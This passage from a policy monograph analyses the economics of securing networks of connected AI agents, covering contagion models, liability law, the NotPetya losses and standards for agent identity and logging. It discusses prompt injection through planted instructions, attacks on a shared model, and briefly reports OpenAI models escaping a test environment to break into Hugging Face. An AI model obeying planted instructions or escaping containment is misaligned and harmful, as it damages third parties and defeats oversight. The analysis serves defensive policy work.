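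All the numbers in the monograph are illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee's work is preliminary and gives their own views, not those of their employers, the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, respectively. They assume every firm faces the same direct risk, although Booker is more exposed than Payer. They also assume that contagion is weak enough to die out and that losses add up, as in the acid rain example, so reassurance between firms would change nothing.

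For agents, the most important assumption is that prevention stops only the breaches that start at a firm, not those that pass through it. The model therefore cannot represent a measure such as the payment cap at Payer.

### When a partner can block the spread

*Network security and contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2016) models firms that can block contagion. Each firm invests to raise its probability of being immune, and an immune firm neither suffers a breach nor passes one on. A firm is a gatekeeper if every route between some two other firms runs through it. A gatekeeper's security protects the firms behind it, but its own incentive to invest depends on how well other firms shield it. When attacks are random and security is expensive enough that all firms invest only a little, every firm invests less than is best for the firms as a group. The shortfall is largest at the firm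 that stands between the most pairs of other firms.

When firms invest more heavily, neglect by one can push others into investing too much, as Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2013) pointed out in an earlier working paper. Suppose a hub developer has four partners, and at most one attack occurs each year, with a 10% chance of starting at each of the five developers. Every unprotected developer the attack reaches loses $4 million, and if it reaches an unprotected hub, it spreads to all the hub's unprotected partners. A $600,000 security package makes a developer completely immune.

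If the hub doesn't buy the package, each partner has an expected loss of $800,000, half from direct attacks and half through the hub, so all four partners buy it. The hub then faces only its direct risk of $400,000 and has no reason to buy. Together, the hub and its partners bear $2.8 million a year in spending and expected losses. If only the hub had bought the package, the total would have been $2.2 million. The partners could cover the hub's extra $200,000 and still save $600,000 in total.

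The more expensive outcome has fewer breaches, an average of 0.1 a year instead of 0.4, so an assessor who only counted incidents would wrongly prefer it. A single owner of the whole network would avoid this problem. *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) describes a model by Goyal and Vigier in which a planner sometimes builds a hub with spokes and puts all the defence at the hub.

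### When precautions push attacks onto others

An attacker who chooses where to start will do more damage than one who strikes at random, especially in a sparsely connected network. By Nagaraj and Lee's formulas, if each infected firm would infect 1.1 others on average, a random attack reaches about 3% of a large network, while an attack that starts at a well-connected firm reaches about 18%. If each would infect two others, the figures are 64% and 80%.

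Attackers also react to defences. Suppose Booker and an unconnected rival each have a 10% chance of a breach that would cost the victim $4 million. A visible extra check costs Booker's developer $150,000 and cuts its risk to 5%, but the attackers move to the rival, whose risk rises to 15%. On average, Booker's developer gains $50,000 and the rival loses $200,000. If the rival buys the same check, both return to a 10% risk, and each has spent $150,000 for no benefit.

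A second model by Acemoglu and colleagues combines this displacement with contagion. The attacker sees every firm's security and decides how likely it is to attack each one. The model subtracts a penalty of θφ_i²/2 from the attacker's gain for attacking firm i with probability φ_i, and the total penalty is smallest when attacks are spread evenly. When θ is high, attacks are nearly random and firms underinvest because they ignore contagion. If all firms occupy interchangeable positions in the network, they always underinvest when θ is at least 1. Firms overinvest only if θ is low enough for the attacker to shift easily towards weaker firms. In one example of overinvestment, two linked firms each choose a 66% chance of immunity, although 63% would be best for the pair.

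Whether firms underinvest also depends on the strength of contagion. *Protecting shared information in networks* (2019) models firms that hold one another's documents. When attackers choose their targets, the firms overinvest if information is unlikely to leak from one to the next and underinvest if it is likely to. In denser networks, firms start to underinvest at a lower probability of a leak.

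Agents face both random and targeted attacks. An instruction planted in a hotel listing can catch any agent that happens to read it, which is close to a random attack. The Drift intruder, by contrast, spent months inside a company that held credentials for the systems of hundreds of others. Diverting an attacker from a target like Drift could still benefit almost everyone, since few other targets would give access to so many companies.

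Displacement also depends on whether attackers can see the precaution. Ayres and Levitt (1998) studied Lojack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, so stealing any car became riskier, and the owners who paid for Lojack received less than a tenth of the total benefit. A developer that hides its monitoring of agents might protect its rivals in the same way, while one that publishes a security badge might send attackers to its rivals.

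Firms can therefore spend too much on one kind of security and too little on another. Bono conjectures, without deriving the result, that they overinvest in private defences, which partly redirect attacks, and underinvest in sharing information about threats, which helps everyone detect them.

Attackers can also move between routes into the same firm. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a route the firm can monitor and one it can't. As monitoring increases, the share of effort on the unmonitored route rises from 14% to almost 100%, and the harm done through it more than doubles. Nagaraj and Lee take this as a warning against relying on detection. But total harm in the same example falls by more than half. The example also assumes that the attacker never gives up, though a real one might.

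### Waiting to see where attacks come

If attackers look for the easiest route, a developer might save money by waiting for them to reveal it before blocking it. Böhme and Moore (2009) make this case in *The Iterated Weakest Link*, where a defender knows several possible routes of attack but not which is easiest. The attacker uses the easiest one each time, and the defender can block routes before or after an attack. The less the defender knows in advance, the stronger the case for waiting, unless late repairs cost much more than early ones.

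Suppose Booker has five possible weaknesses, each costing $50,000 to fix, and attackers will find only one worth exploiting. Fixing all five costs $250,000. If the developer waits, it loses $100,000 in one attack and spends $50,000 fixing the weakness that was exploited, for a total of $150,000. Apparent underinvestment can therefore be sensible, even without any free riding.

Waiting may still be wrong for the group. If the attack also costs travellers and partners $150,000, the total cost of waiting is $300,000, and fixing all five weaknesses at the start would have been cheaper. Waiting is also a poor plan for irreversible harm, such as the theft of passport details.

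Past attacks may also be a poor guide to the worst future ones. Nagaraj and Lee argue that most recorded incidents come from criminals seeking profit, who avoid heavily defended shared systems because of the high cost and risk of punishment. Attackers who mainly want to cause damage may not appear in the record until the first disaster.

### Many agents built on one model

Booker, its rivals and thousands of unrelated agents may all run on the same company's language model. An attacker who finds wording that reliably defeats the model's defences, or who corrupts an update to the model, could harm many developers at once, even if their agents never exchange a message. Insurers worry about accumulation risk for the same reason.

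Nagaraj and Lee calculate when the shared model becomes the better target. Their attacker can strike either the model, which harms all K agents that use it, or one separate target. The model is more attractive once K exceeds:

K* = (C + P − c + g) / G

Here C is the cost of attacking the model, P is the expected punishment for doing so, c is the cost of attacking the separate target, g is the gain from that target, and G is the gain from the model per agent that uses it.

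For example, suppose that attacking the model costs $3 million, carries an expected punishment equivalent to another $2 million, and yields $50,000 for each agent that uses the model. Attacking a separate target costs $20,000 and yields $200,000. The threshold is then 103.6, so the attacker prefers the model once 104 agents use it. Each extra $1 million needed to defeat the model's defences raises the threshold by 20 agents.

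Attackers differ in how much they care about profit and punishment. In Nagaraj and Lee's illustration, a profit-seeking attacker switches to the shared model at 36 agents, but one who mainly wants to cause damage switches at only five.

Each developer that adopts a popular model makes it slightly more attractive to attackers, which raises the risk for everyone already using it. No developer has a reason to consider this added risk to others when choosing a model. The model's provider can do the most to reduce the risk but bears only part of the loss.

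The formula probably exaggerates the danger if K is the number of customers. Agents that share a model can have different permissions, filters and payment limits, so an attack that empties one account may fail against another. K should be the number of agents that the same attack would harm. Moving to several smaller providers could increase the danger if each has weaker security than the large one, which can spread the cost of good defences over many customers.

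### A test for over- and underinvestment

An assessor can add up the losses a precaution would prevent at other firms and among customers, then subtract the losses it would shift onto anyone else. The developer has too little reason to take the precaution if the result is positive, and too much if it is negative.

Suppose a new check would save Booker's developer $80,000 a year and save Booker's partners and customers $120,000. Some of the attackers it stops will move to a rival, where they do the same damage. If the check costs $100,000, Booker's developer won't buy it. That is underinvestment if fewer than half of the attacks move, because the check would save everyone together more than it costs. If the check costs $60,000, the developer will buy it, but if more than 70% of the attacks move, it costs more than it saves everyone together.

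Nobody can measure precisely what share of attacks moves to other targets, but security testers can ask what an attacker would try next. A precaution that makes the whole type of attack less profitable, such as a payment cap at Payer that applies to every booking agent, should divert few attacks. One that only makes Booker look harder to attack than its rivals may divert nearly all of them. In a dense network with strong contagion, the assessor should expect underinvestment unless there is good evidence of displacement.

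### What NotPetya cost

On 27 June 2017, attackers used the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax-accounting program, to install destructive software, later known as NotPetya, on its customers' computers. The American and British governments blamed Russia's military. NotPetya spread by itself within company networks. It used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier, but it also stole passwords, which let it reach computers whose owners had installed the fix.

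Greenberg (2018), in *The Untold Story of NotPetya*, reported losses of about $870 million at the drug company Merck, $400 million at FedEx and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk. A White House estimate put the total at more than $10 billion. The developer of M.E.Doc was a small company that could have paid for only a small fraction of this, so its own possible losses gave it little reason to guard against damage that large.

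Bono criticises Acemoglu and colleagues for assuming that a firm's defences work as well against contagion as against direct attack, using the compromise of the software supplier SolarWinds as the example. NotPetya also supports the objection. Companies that would have blocked a stranger's program installed NotPetya because it arrived as an update from a supplier they trusted. Agents that accept tool updates or instructions from known partners are exposed in the same way.

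The losses also spread to firms that the software never reached. In *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023) compared customers of the affected companies with similar firms that had other suppliers. They estimated that the customers lost about $7.3 billion in profits, roughly four times the losses of the companies hit directly. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers suffered more. Nagaraj and Lee cite this study as evidence of a real contagion network, though the losses spread between these firms mostly through missing deliveries and halted services, not malicious code.

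The fourfold figure overstates the loss to society if rivals gained some of the sales that the customers lost. Even so, it suggests that an inventory of links should include firms that merely depend on an agent's service. If Booker stopped working for a week, a conference organiser could lose money without receiving a harmful message from Booker.

If M.E.Doc had been more secure, the attackers might have switched to another program, since they seem to have wanted to disrupt Ukraine by any available route. But hardly any other program ran in so many Ukrainian companies, so an attack through the next-best one would probably have done less damage. The switch would therefore have cancelled only part of the benefit of better security.

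## Making developers pay for the harm: liability

The small company behind M.E.Doc had little financial reason to guard against billions of dollars in losses to other people. Liability gives a developer that reason by making it compensate the people its product harms. If Booker's developer had to repay the $6 million that a breach costs others, it would bear the full $10 million loss and raise its yearly security spending from $216,000 to $400,000. A court would only have to establish who caused the damage and how large it was, not how spending affects the risk of a breach, which nobody has measured for agents.

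### Strict liability, negligence and safe harbours

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its agent causes, no matter how careful the developer was. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. A safe harbour exempts a developer from liability if it has met a standard published in advance.

Suppose a court considers $400,000 a year to be reasonable care for Booker. A developer that spends this much also bears its own expected loss of $200,000, for a total of $600,000. If it spends less, it becomes liable for everyone's losses, and its expected cost is at least $900,000. So it meets the standard, and negligence produces the same spending as strict liability.

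Negligence and strict liability differ in who bears the remaining risk. Under negligence, other people still have an expected loss of $300,000 a year. Booker's developer ignores this loss when deciding how widely to deploy its agent, so it may deploy it too widely, as in Choi's model. But Payer's developer still has a reason to cap payments. Strict liability would remove that reason if it guaranteed Payer's developer a full refund, unless the court reduced compensation for careless victims.

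Negligence also requires the court to judge the right level of care, and a mistake can be expensive. Booker's developer would spend up to about $787,000 to meet the court's standard and avoid liability. If the court set the standard at $700,000, the total expected cost to everyone would be $1,013,000 a year, slightly more than the $1,007,000 with no liability.

Courts usually ask whether one missing precaution should have been taken, rather than judging a whole budget. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, the American judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. By this test, Booker's developer would be negligent if it left out a $50,000 check that would have cut the yearly risk of a $10 million loss by one percentage point, because that reduction is worth $100,000 a year.

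DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) reviewed proposals for software liability and found little sign of agreement on whether to base it on negligence or on defective products.

A safe harbour gives developers more certainty, but a weak one can undo the effect of liability. If $100,000 of precautions were enough for an exemption, Booker's developer would go back to spending $216,000. The Illinois General Assembly's bill *SB3444* (2026) would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms" if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that was careless but not reckless could therefore owe nothing. How much care the bill would encourage depends on what the protocol has to contain.

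### Finding the cheapest preventer

Suppose fake hotel listings cause expected losses of $300,000 a year. Booker's developer could prevent these losses by spending $150,000 to screen listings, or Payer's developer could prevent them by spending $50,000 to add a payment cap. Economists often recommend placing liability on the party that can prevent a loss most cheaply, which here is Payer's developer.

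If a court made Booker's developer liable instead, that developer could pay Payer's developer to add the cap, and both would gain at any price between $50,000 and $150,000. The court's choice of whom to hold liable matters more when such deals are hard to make, for instance because Booker sends requests to hundreds of payment agents.

Varian shows that the rule works when security depends on total effort. The developer with the lowest cost of effort should pay a fine equal to everyone else's losses if the network fails. The fine can go to the victims as compensation. Compensated victims will make no effort themselves, but in this case it is best for the developer with the lowest cost to do all the work. Varian warns that too much compensation could lead people to seek out injury, and expects each failure to attract many plaintiffs.

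When security depends on the least careful developer, making one developer pay for all the harm can be disastrous. In the weakest-link version of the booking network, suppose Booker's developer had to compensate the other two fully for any failure. They would receive the same amount whether or not the network stayed secure, so they would make no effort to secure it. Booker's developer could not make up for this, and in the model the network would be certain to fail.

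Varian's solution is a negligence rule that holds every developer to the best level of effort, which in the example costs each one $167,000. If the other two meet this standard, a developer that does less owes them their losses, so it prefers to meet the standard too. With a shared standard, developers also know what to expect from one another, which helps them avoid the outcomes in which everybody does too little.

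The rule does not make every developer willing to take part. Assistant's developer would spend $167,000 for an expected benefit of about $162,500, so it would rather leave the network unless the others shared its costs.

### When a developer cannot pay

Suppose Booker's developer has only $5 million to lose before it becomes insolvent. A breach costs it $4 million directly, which leaves $1 million for victims who have lost $6 million. Under strict liability, the developer treats a breach as costing $5 million and spends about $254,000 on security. Liability then closes only a fifth of the gap between $216,000 and $400,000.

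Negligence works better here because a developer can avoid liability by being careful. Booker's developer has an expected cost of $600,000 if it meets a $400,000 standard. If it ignores the standard, its best choice is still to spend $254,000, which gives an expected cost of $607,000. It therefore complies, but saves only about $7,000 by doing so. If it had less than $4.9 million to lose, it would ignore the standard.

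A large company could exploit this limit by running a risky agent through a subsidiary with few assets. Lawmakers can respond by requiring insurance or by making firms jointly and severally liable, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any one of them. That firm then has to recover the others' shares. If Payer's developer might have to pay for Booker's failures, it has a reason to examine Booker's security before connecting. But it may sometimes pay for a breach it could not have prevented.

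### Evidence from cash machines

Court cases from the period of Anderson's comparison show how differently the United States and Britain treated customers who disputed cash-machine withdrawals. In *Judd v. Citibank* (1980), a New York court believed a customer who denied making withdrawals, despite the bank's computer records. In Britain, a police officer, John Munden, complained in 1992 about withdrawals from an account at the Halifax building society. The Halifax insisted that its systems were secure, and a court convicted Munden of attempted fraud. He won an appeal in 1996 after the Halifax refused to let Anderson, the defence's expert, examine those systems.

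The countries differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of liability. But American banks spent less than British ones, so bigger budgets cannot explain why they had less fraud. A bank that must refund customers needs to find out how thieves are getting in, while one that can reject complaints may spend its money defending its records in court.

### Evidence from chip cards

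The United States later tried a more precise change in liability. Criminals can copy a payment card's magnetic stripe onto a fake card. A chip prevents this by producing a new code for each purchase, but the chip works only if the bank issues a chip card and the shop has a chip reader.

Before October 2015, when someone used a counterfeit card in a shop, the bank that issued the genuine card usually bore the loss. Visa, Mastercard and other card networks then changed their rules so that the shop's side bore the loss if the genuine card had a chip and the shop could not read it. The issuing bank still paid if both sides had adopted chips or neither had. This resembles Varian's negligence rule, since both sides had to act and, if only one did, the other paid.

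According to Visa, the number of American merchant locations that accepted chip cards rose from about 392,000 in September 2015 to about 3.7 million by 2019. Visa also reported that losses from counterfeit cards at merchants that had upgraded were 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. That figure overstates the effect on the whole market, because criminals could take counterfeit cards to shops that had not upgraded.

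Criminals could also move online, where a chip offers no protection. A 2018 study by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, found that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. The total rose by about $400 million. These figures suggest that an assessor should measure total losses, not only the type of fraud that a new rule covers. They do not show that the change in liability failed, because some of the rise in remote fraud would probably have happened anyway as online shopping grew.

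The change also penalised some merchants that had tried to comply. B&R Supermarket, a Florida grocer, sued the card networks in 2016, complaining that it had bought chip readers but still had to pay for fraud while it waited for the networks to certify them. The networks postponed the change until 2021 for petrol stations, where new equipment was expensive. A similar rule for agents would need a test that developers could pass before the rule took effect.

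Private companies introduced this rule through their contracts, without new legislation. A payment company or a large agent platform could do the same for its partners, though it could not bind developers who have no contract with it.

### Liability for software that users must update

Sometimes a software vendor cannot prevent a loss alone, because users also have to install its patches. *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) models this problem for software on a network, with particular attention to zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before the vendor has released a patch.

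*A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* compares three policies. Under loss liability, the vendor compensates users for some or all of the damage from a zero-day attack. Under patch liability, the vendor pays users' costs of installing a repair when someone discovers the flaw before attackers use it. The third policy sets a legal minimum for security during development.

August and Tunca found that loss liability did not improve welfare in the short run, when the vendor could not yet make its software more secure. In the long run, it increased security investment and welfare if zero-day attacks were unlikely enough, but remained ineffective if they were likely. If zero-day attacks were common and patches were not too expensive to install, the best policy was to make the vendor pay part of the patching costs. If the attacks were rare enough, a legal minimum for security could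 be better than either kind of liability.

The model fits agent toolkits fairly well. To get the October repairs to the official MCP toolkit, developers had to install an update and, for some flaws, change their own code. If the maintainers had to pay part of that cost, they would have more reason to choose safe defaults. Planted instructions are also somewhat like frequent zero-day attacks, because no patch fully removes the weakness they exploit. This is a reason to doubt that loss liability alone would work for toolkits.

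But the result is less discouraging for Booker, because its developer runs the agent and can change it for every customer at once, without relying on travellers to install anything.

### The European Union's new law

The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), formally Directive 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for defective products even without proof that they were careless. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product even when customers use it as an online service. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*.

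An injured person still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If an agent followed planted instructions, the outcome may therefore depend largely on how much safety a court thinks the public is entitled to expect from an agent whose weakness is well known and cannot be removed completely.

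Two parts of the test matter especially for connected agents. Courts must consider "the reasonably foreseeable effect on the product of other products" that people can be expected to use with it, "including by means of inter-connection". Booker's developer therefore could not defend an unsafe design by arguing that Booker was harmless until it connected to Payer, since the connection was foreseeable. Courts must also consider "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements". If a defect contributed to the damage, the developer's liability is not reduced even if a criminal exploited the defect.

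A developer can also be liable for someone else's component if it authorised the connection. Merely making a connection technically possible, or recommending a brand, does not count as authorising it. Assistant's developer would probably be responsible for a defect in Booker if it presented Booker as part of its own service, but probably not if Assistant only found Booker's agent card.

The law covers a narrow range of losses. Only natural persons can claim for their own damage, and the damage must involve death, injury, or property or data that they do not use professionally. Privacy violations and purely financial losses are not enough. In the booking network, Payer's developer could not use the law to recover its $4 million because it is a company. Travellers probably could not recover the remaining $2 million either, since it consists of unrefunded charges and the cost of replacing cards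 and passports. The law might therefore not increase what Booker's developer has to pay. A traveller would have a stronger claim if a planted instruction made Assistant delete their only copies of family photographs.

Other laws may fill part of the gap, since the directive leaves contract claims, national negligence law and data-protection law in place. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses both renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with agents and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the firms involved.

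### American law and proposed bills

The Trump administration wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new safety rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt existing law covers agents that act against their developers' wishes.

Computer-crime law has a gap because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent. Zick points out that no person at OpenAI intended to break into Hugging Face. The act lets victims sue, but it expressly excludes claims for negligent software design. In the booking network, the person who planted the instruction may well have broken the law, but victims may never find that person, and Booker's developer had no criminal intent.

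Zick thinks ordinary negligence law may fit the OpenAI case better, because the company deliberately switched off safeguards and tested the models in an environment that failed to contain them. But many American courts reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses, which make up most of the damage in the booking network.

Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It creates no new right to compensation, and a defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that its agent did not cause it or that another firm was partly at fault. Booker's developer, for example, could argue that Payer's developer was partly at fault for accepting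 a suspicious request.

Members of Congress have proposed broader changes in a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That would address the problem of intent directly, although most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. But if the rule applied only to firms that train models, it might not cover Booker's developer, which builds on another company's model and may be able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

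Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of agents liable for hacking incidents, with criminal and civil penalties (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Including operators matters because the firm that gives an agent its permissions can often limit the damage more cheaply than the firm that trained the model. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act would instead apply product liability law to AI systems, and the grounds for a claim would include defective design and failure to warn, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

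### Proving which agent caused the loss

Liability changes a developer's budget only if victims can trace their losses to that developer. If victims can trace half of Booker's breaches, its developer treats a breach as costing $7 million instead of $10 million, and spends $318,000 on security. Doubling the compensation for the breaches they do trace would restore the incentive to spend $400,000, but would also make the developer more likely to become insolvent.

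Tracing harm is harder when several firms each hold part of the record. On the way to Hugging Face, OpenAI's models used an opening that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left exposed. *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, published by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler after the incident, recommends keeping logs that can be used to reconstruct an agent's actions from prompt to outcome and distinguish them from human actions.

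The European Union directive partly addresses this problem by letting a court order the developer to disclose its evidence once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A rule like this would have helped Munden. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the developer can then try to prove otherwise. A court can also presume a defect if the law required the product to keep a log and the log is missing.

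Joint and several liability also helps, because a traveller does not have to work out each liable developer's share, which the developers can settle afterwards. Schneier, in *Information Security and Externalities*, argues for dividing responsibility among everyone involved in an attack. But the European rules do not help one company sue another for its own losses. Payer's developer would need a contract requiring Booker's developer to keep logs and cooperate after a breach.

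### Contracts that disclaim liability

A developer might try to escape liability with a disclaimer in its terms of use. Lawfare's *Bad Code* describes court decisions that interpreted software licences against users. If Booker's terms excluded all liability and courts enforced them, its developer could go back to spending $216,000.

Lawmakers can refuse to recognise such terms. The European directive does not let a contract limit a developer's liability to an injured person. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, would ban liability waivers and cancel contracts that force others to cover the most advanced AI developers' liability. A disclaimer also does not obviously bind strangers who never accepted it, such as the employer whose expense agent receives Payer's receipts.

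Contracts between developers can still be useful. If Payer's developer can prevent fraud most cheaply, it can reasonably accept responsibility in return for a fee. A complete ban on shifting liability would prevent some of these deals. The directive lets small software firms shift liability within limits. A larger manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree not to recover compensation from that firm, but the injured person can still claim in full.

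Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable and base each one's share on its actual contribution to the harm. That would discourage a powerful developer from pushing its losses onto a small partner, but courts would have to estimate how much each one contributed.

### The burden on open-source authors

Volunteers who give away their code could not afford to compensate everyone who uses it. Strict liability might lead them to stop publishing, and the network would then lose tools that many developers share.

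The European directive therefore excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects. This places the cost on a firm that earns money from the software and gives it a reason to test the code or help pay for its upkeep. Before Heartbleed, the companies that relied on OpenSSL had no such legal pressure.

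The exemption conflicts with the cheapest-preventer rule when the maintainers could fix a flaw once for everyone. A foundation that publishes an agent toolkit for free would probably fall outside the directive, while thousands of developers that use the toolkit could be liable. Each developer would have reason to want a central fix, but also to let someone else pay for it. Liability might work better if the companies that rely on the toolkit agreed to share the maintainers' costs.

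### Whether liability discourages disclosure

A developer that fears lawsuits may hide a breach, avoid investigating it or keep fewer records. Its partners would then learn too late that they need to replace their tokens. In the Drift theft, a delay of a few days left some customers believing they were safe.

Lawmakers can protect information sharing without excusing the harm. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft US bill that would extend liability protections for companies that share information about cyber threats. Under the European directive, releasing an update does not in itself prove that the earlier version was defective, so a developer can fix a flaw without automatically admitting liability.

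Time limits can also make hiding a breach less attractive. Under the directive, the three-year period for bringing a claim begins only when the victim knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. In most cases, claims expire ten years after the product reaches the market. A developer that hides a breach may still escape liability if nobody discovers it in that time, so courts and lawmakers would have to make concealment more expensive than prompt disclosure.

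## Setting minimum requirements: standards and certification

A developer may never pay for the harm a breach causes if it hides the breach until the deadline for suing has passed, or goes bankrupt first. Minimum requirements, set by law, contract or an industry scheme, are precautions that every developer must take. Inspectors can check them even when nothing has gone wrong, so enforcement doesn't depend on finding the culprit after a breach.

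### When a minimum works better than liability

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works better when firms understand their own risks better than a regulator does, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them. Regulation works better when firms could not pay for the harm they cause or would probably escape a lawsuit. Both conditions can hold for connected agents, and Shavell argued that using the two together is often best.

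Under strict liability, Booker's developer would spend about $254,000 on security if it had only $5 million to lose, and $318,000 if victims could trace only half of its breaches. A rule requiring $400,000 of precautions would produce the right spending in both cases, as long as the developer could afford them and an inspector could confirm that they worked.

A minimum is also useful when security depends on the least careful developer. In the weakest-link version of the booking network, requiring $167,000 of effort from all three developers would raise the chance of staying secure from at most 50% to 81%. Varian's negligence rule requires the same effort, but an inspector could enforce a minimum before anything went wrong.

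### The cost of one minimum for everyone

A uniform minimum can be far too strict for some developers. Suppose a developer runs an agent that recommends restaurants and can't pay for anything. Its chance of a breach is 25%, the same as Booker's, and security spending reduces that chance equally for both, but a breach would cost all parties a total of $1 million instead of $10 million. A security budget of about $58,000 would minimize the total expected cost, at about $216,000 a year. A $400,000 minimum would reduce the chance of a breach to 5% but raise the total to $450,000.

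That is worse than having no rule. If the restaurant agent's developer bore 40% of the loss, as Booker's developer does, it would choose to spend nothing, and the total expected cost would be $250,000.

| Minimum security spending | Total cost, Booker | Total cost, restaurant agent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,007,000 | $250,000 | $1,257,000 |
| $400,000 for both | $900,000 | $450,000 | $1,350,000 |
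| $58,000 for both | $1,007,000 | $216,000 | $1,223,000 |
| $400,000 for Booker, $58,000 for the restaurant agent | $900,000 | $216,000 | $1,116,000 |

If both developers must meet the same minimum, the best minimum is $58,000. Booker's developer already spends more than that, so the rule would not reduce the larger problem. The high minimum would also raise the restaurant developer's own expected cost from $100,000 to $420,000 a year, which might lead it to withdraw a useful agent.

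Separate minimums work much better, but a regulator can't observe expected losses directly. It can observe permissions, so the stricter rules could apply to any agent that can request payments or hold passport details. A developer might then split one powerful agent into several that each avoid the stricter rules. The restaurant agent could also become more dangerous if it began sending text to Booker, so an agent's category should depend on both its own permissions and what an attacker could reach through its partners.

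### What a standard for agents has to specify

Agents often log in with their users' own credentials, which makes it hard to tell who did what. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a short-lived identity also tied to verifiable facts, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model. The receiving system would check these facts each time the agent did something critical, so Payer could detect that Booker's software had changed since Booker's developer last vouched for it.

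A standard should also limit what each token permits. NIST describes two specifications that could help. Rich Authorization Requests let an agent ask for a specific permission instead of broad access. Transaction Tokens, still under development, are meant to ensure that authority shrinks as one agent delegates to another. Assistant could then authorise Booker to spend up to $300 at one hotel, and Booker could not ask Payer for $3,000. Such limits are harder to set in advance for open-ended tasks. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks how a firm can grant only the necessary access when it can't fully predict what an agent will need to do.

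Anyone who holds an ordinary access token can use it, as happened with Drift's customers. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession requires the sender to prove that it also holds a secret key, so a copied token isn't enough. An intruder deep inside a developer's systems might steal the key too, so the standard should also require that tokens expire quickly and that developers can cancel them immediately. In September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

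To make harm traceable, each developer's logs should record which agent acted and on whose authority. The logs should also use a shared task identifier so that investigators can match Assistant's records with Booker's and Payer's. Asking the user to approve every step is a poor substitute. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them, so an approval in the log may not show that anyone made a decision.

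Finally, a standard should specify whom a developer must tell about a breach, and how soon. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, covers part of this. (A September executive order told US agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for all artificial intelligence.) The ten voluntary practices include coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and keeping a channel open for reports from outsiders. Such a channel might have helped Hugging Face, which didn't know whose agents had broken in.

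The guidance focuses on agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take. It counts actions caused by a planted instruction as instructed, so a theft through a fake hotel listing would normally fall outside its definition of a "control incident". Ordinary guidance on cyberattacks would still apply, but a standard for connected agents would need to cover both uninstructed actions and those caused by planted instructions.

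### Prescribing measures or results

A standard can require particular measures, such as screening hotel listings, or a result, such as resisting a certain share of test attacks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares the choice to asking whether a car has brakes or how quickly it can stop. Measures are easier to inspect, but a developer can pass by installing a useless filter. Requiring a result lets each developer find the cheapest way to achieve it.

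Results are harder to test when attackers adapt. Suppose testers try 1,000 planted instructions on Booker and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who planted 10,000 similar instructions might succeed about 30 times. The attacker can also use wording that the testers never tried, and a developer may train its agent to pass the known test without making it much safer.

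The Frontier Model Forum notes that many agent security problems still lack standard benchmarks. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, calls for evaluations that reflect attacks that adapt and improve over time. Until such evaluations exist, a standard can prescribe measures with predictable effects, such as a payment cap enforced outside the language model. It can use tests for measures with less predictable effects, such as text screening.

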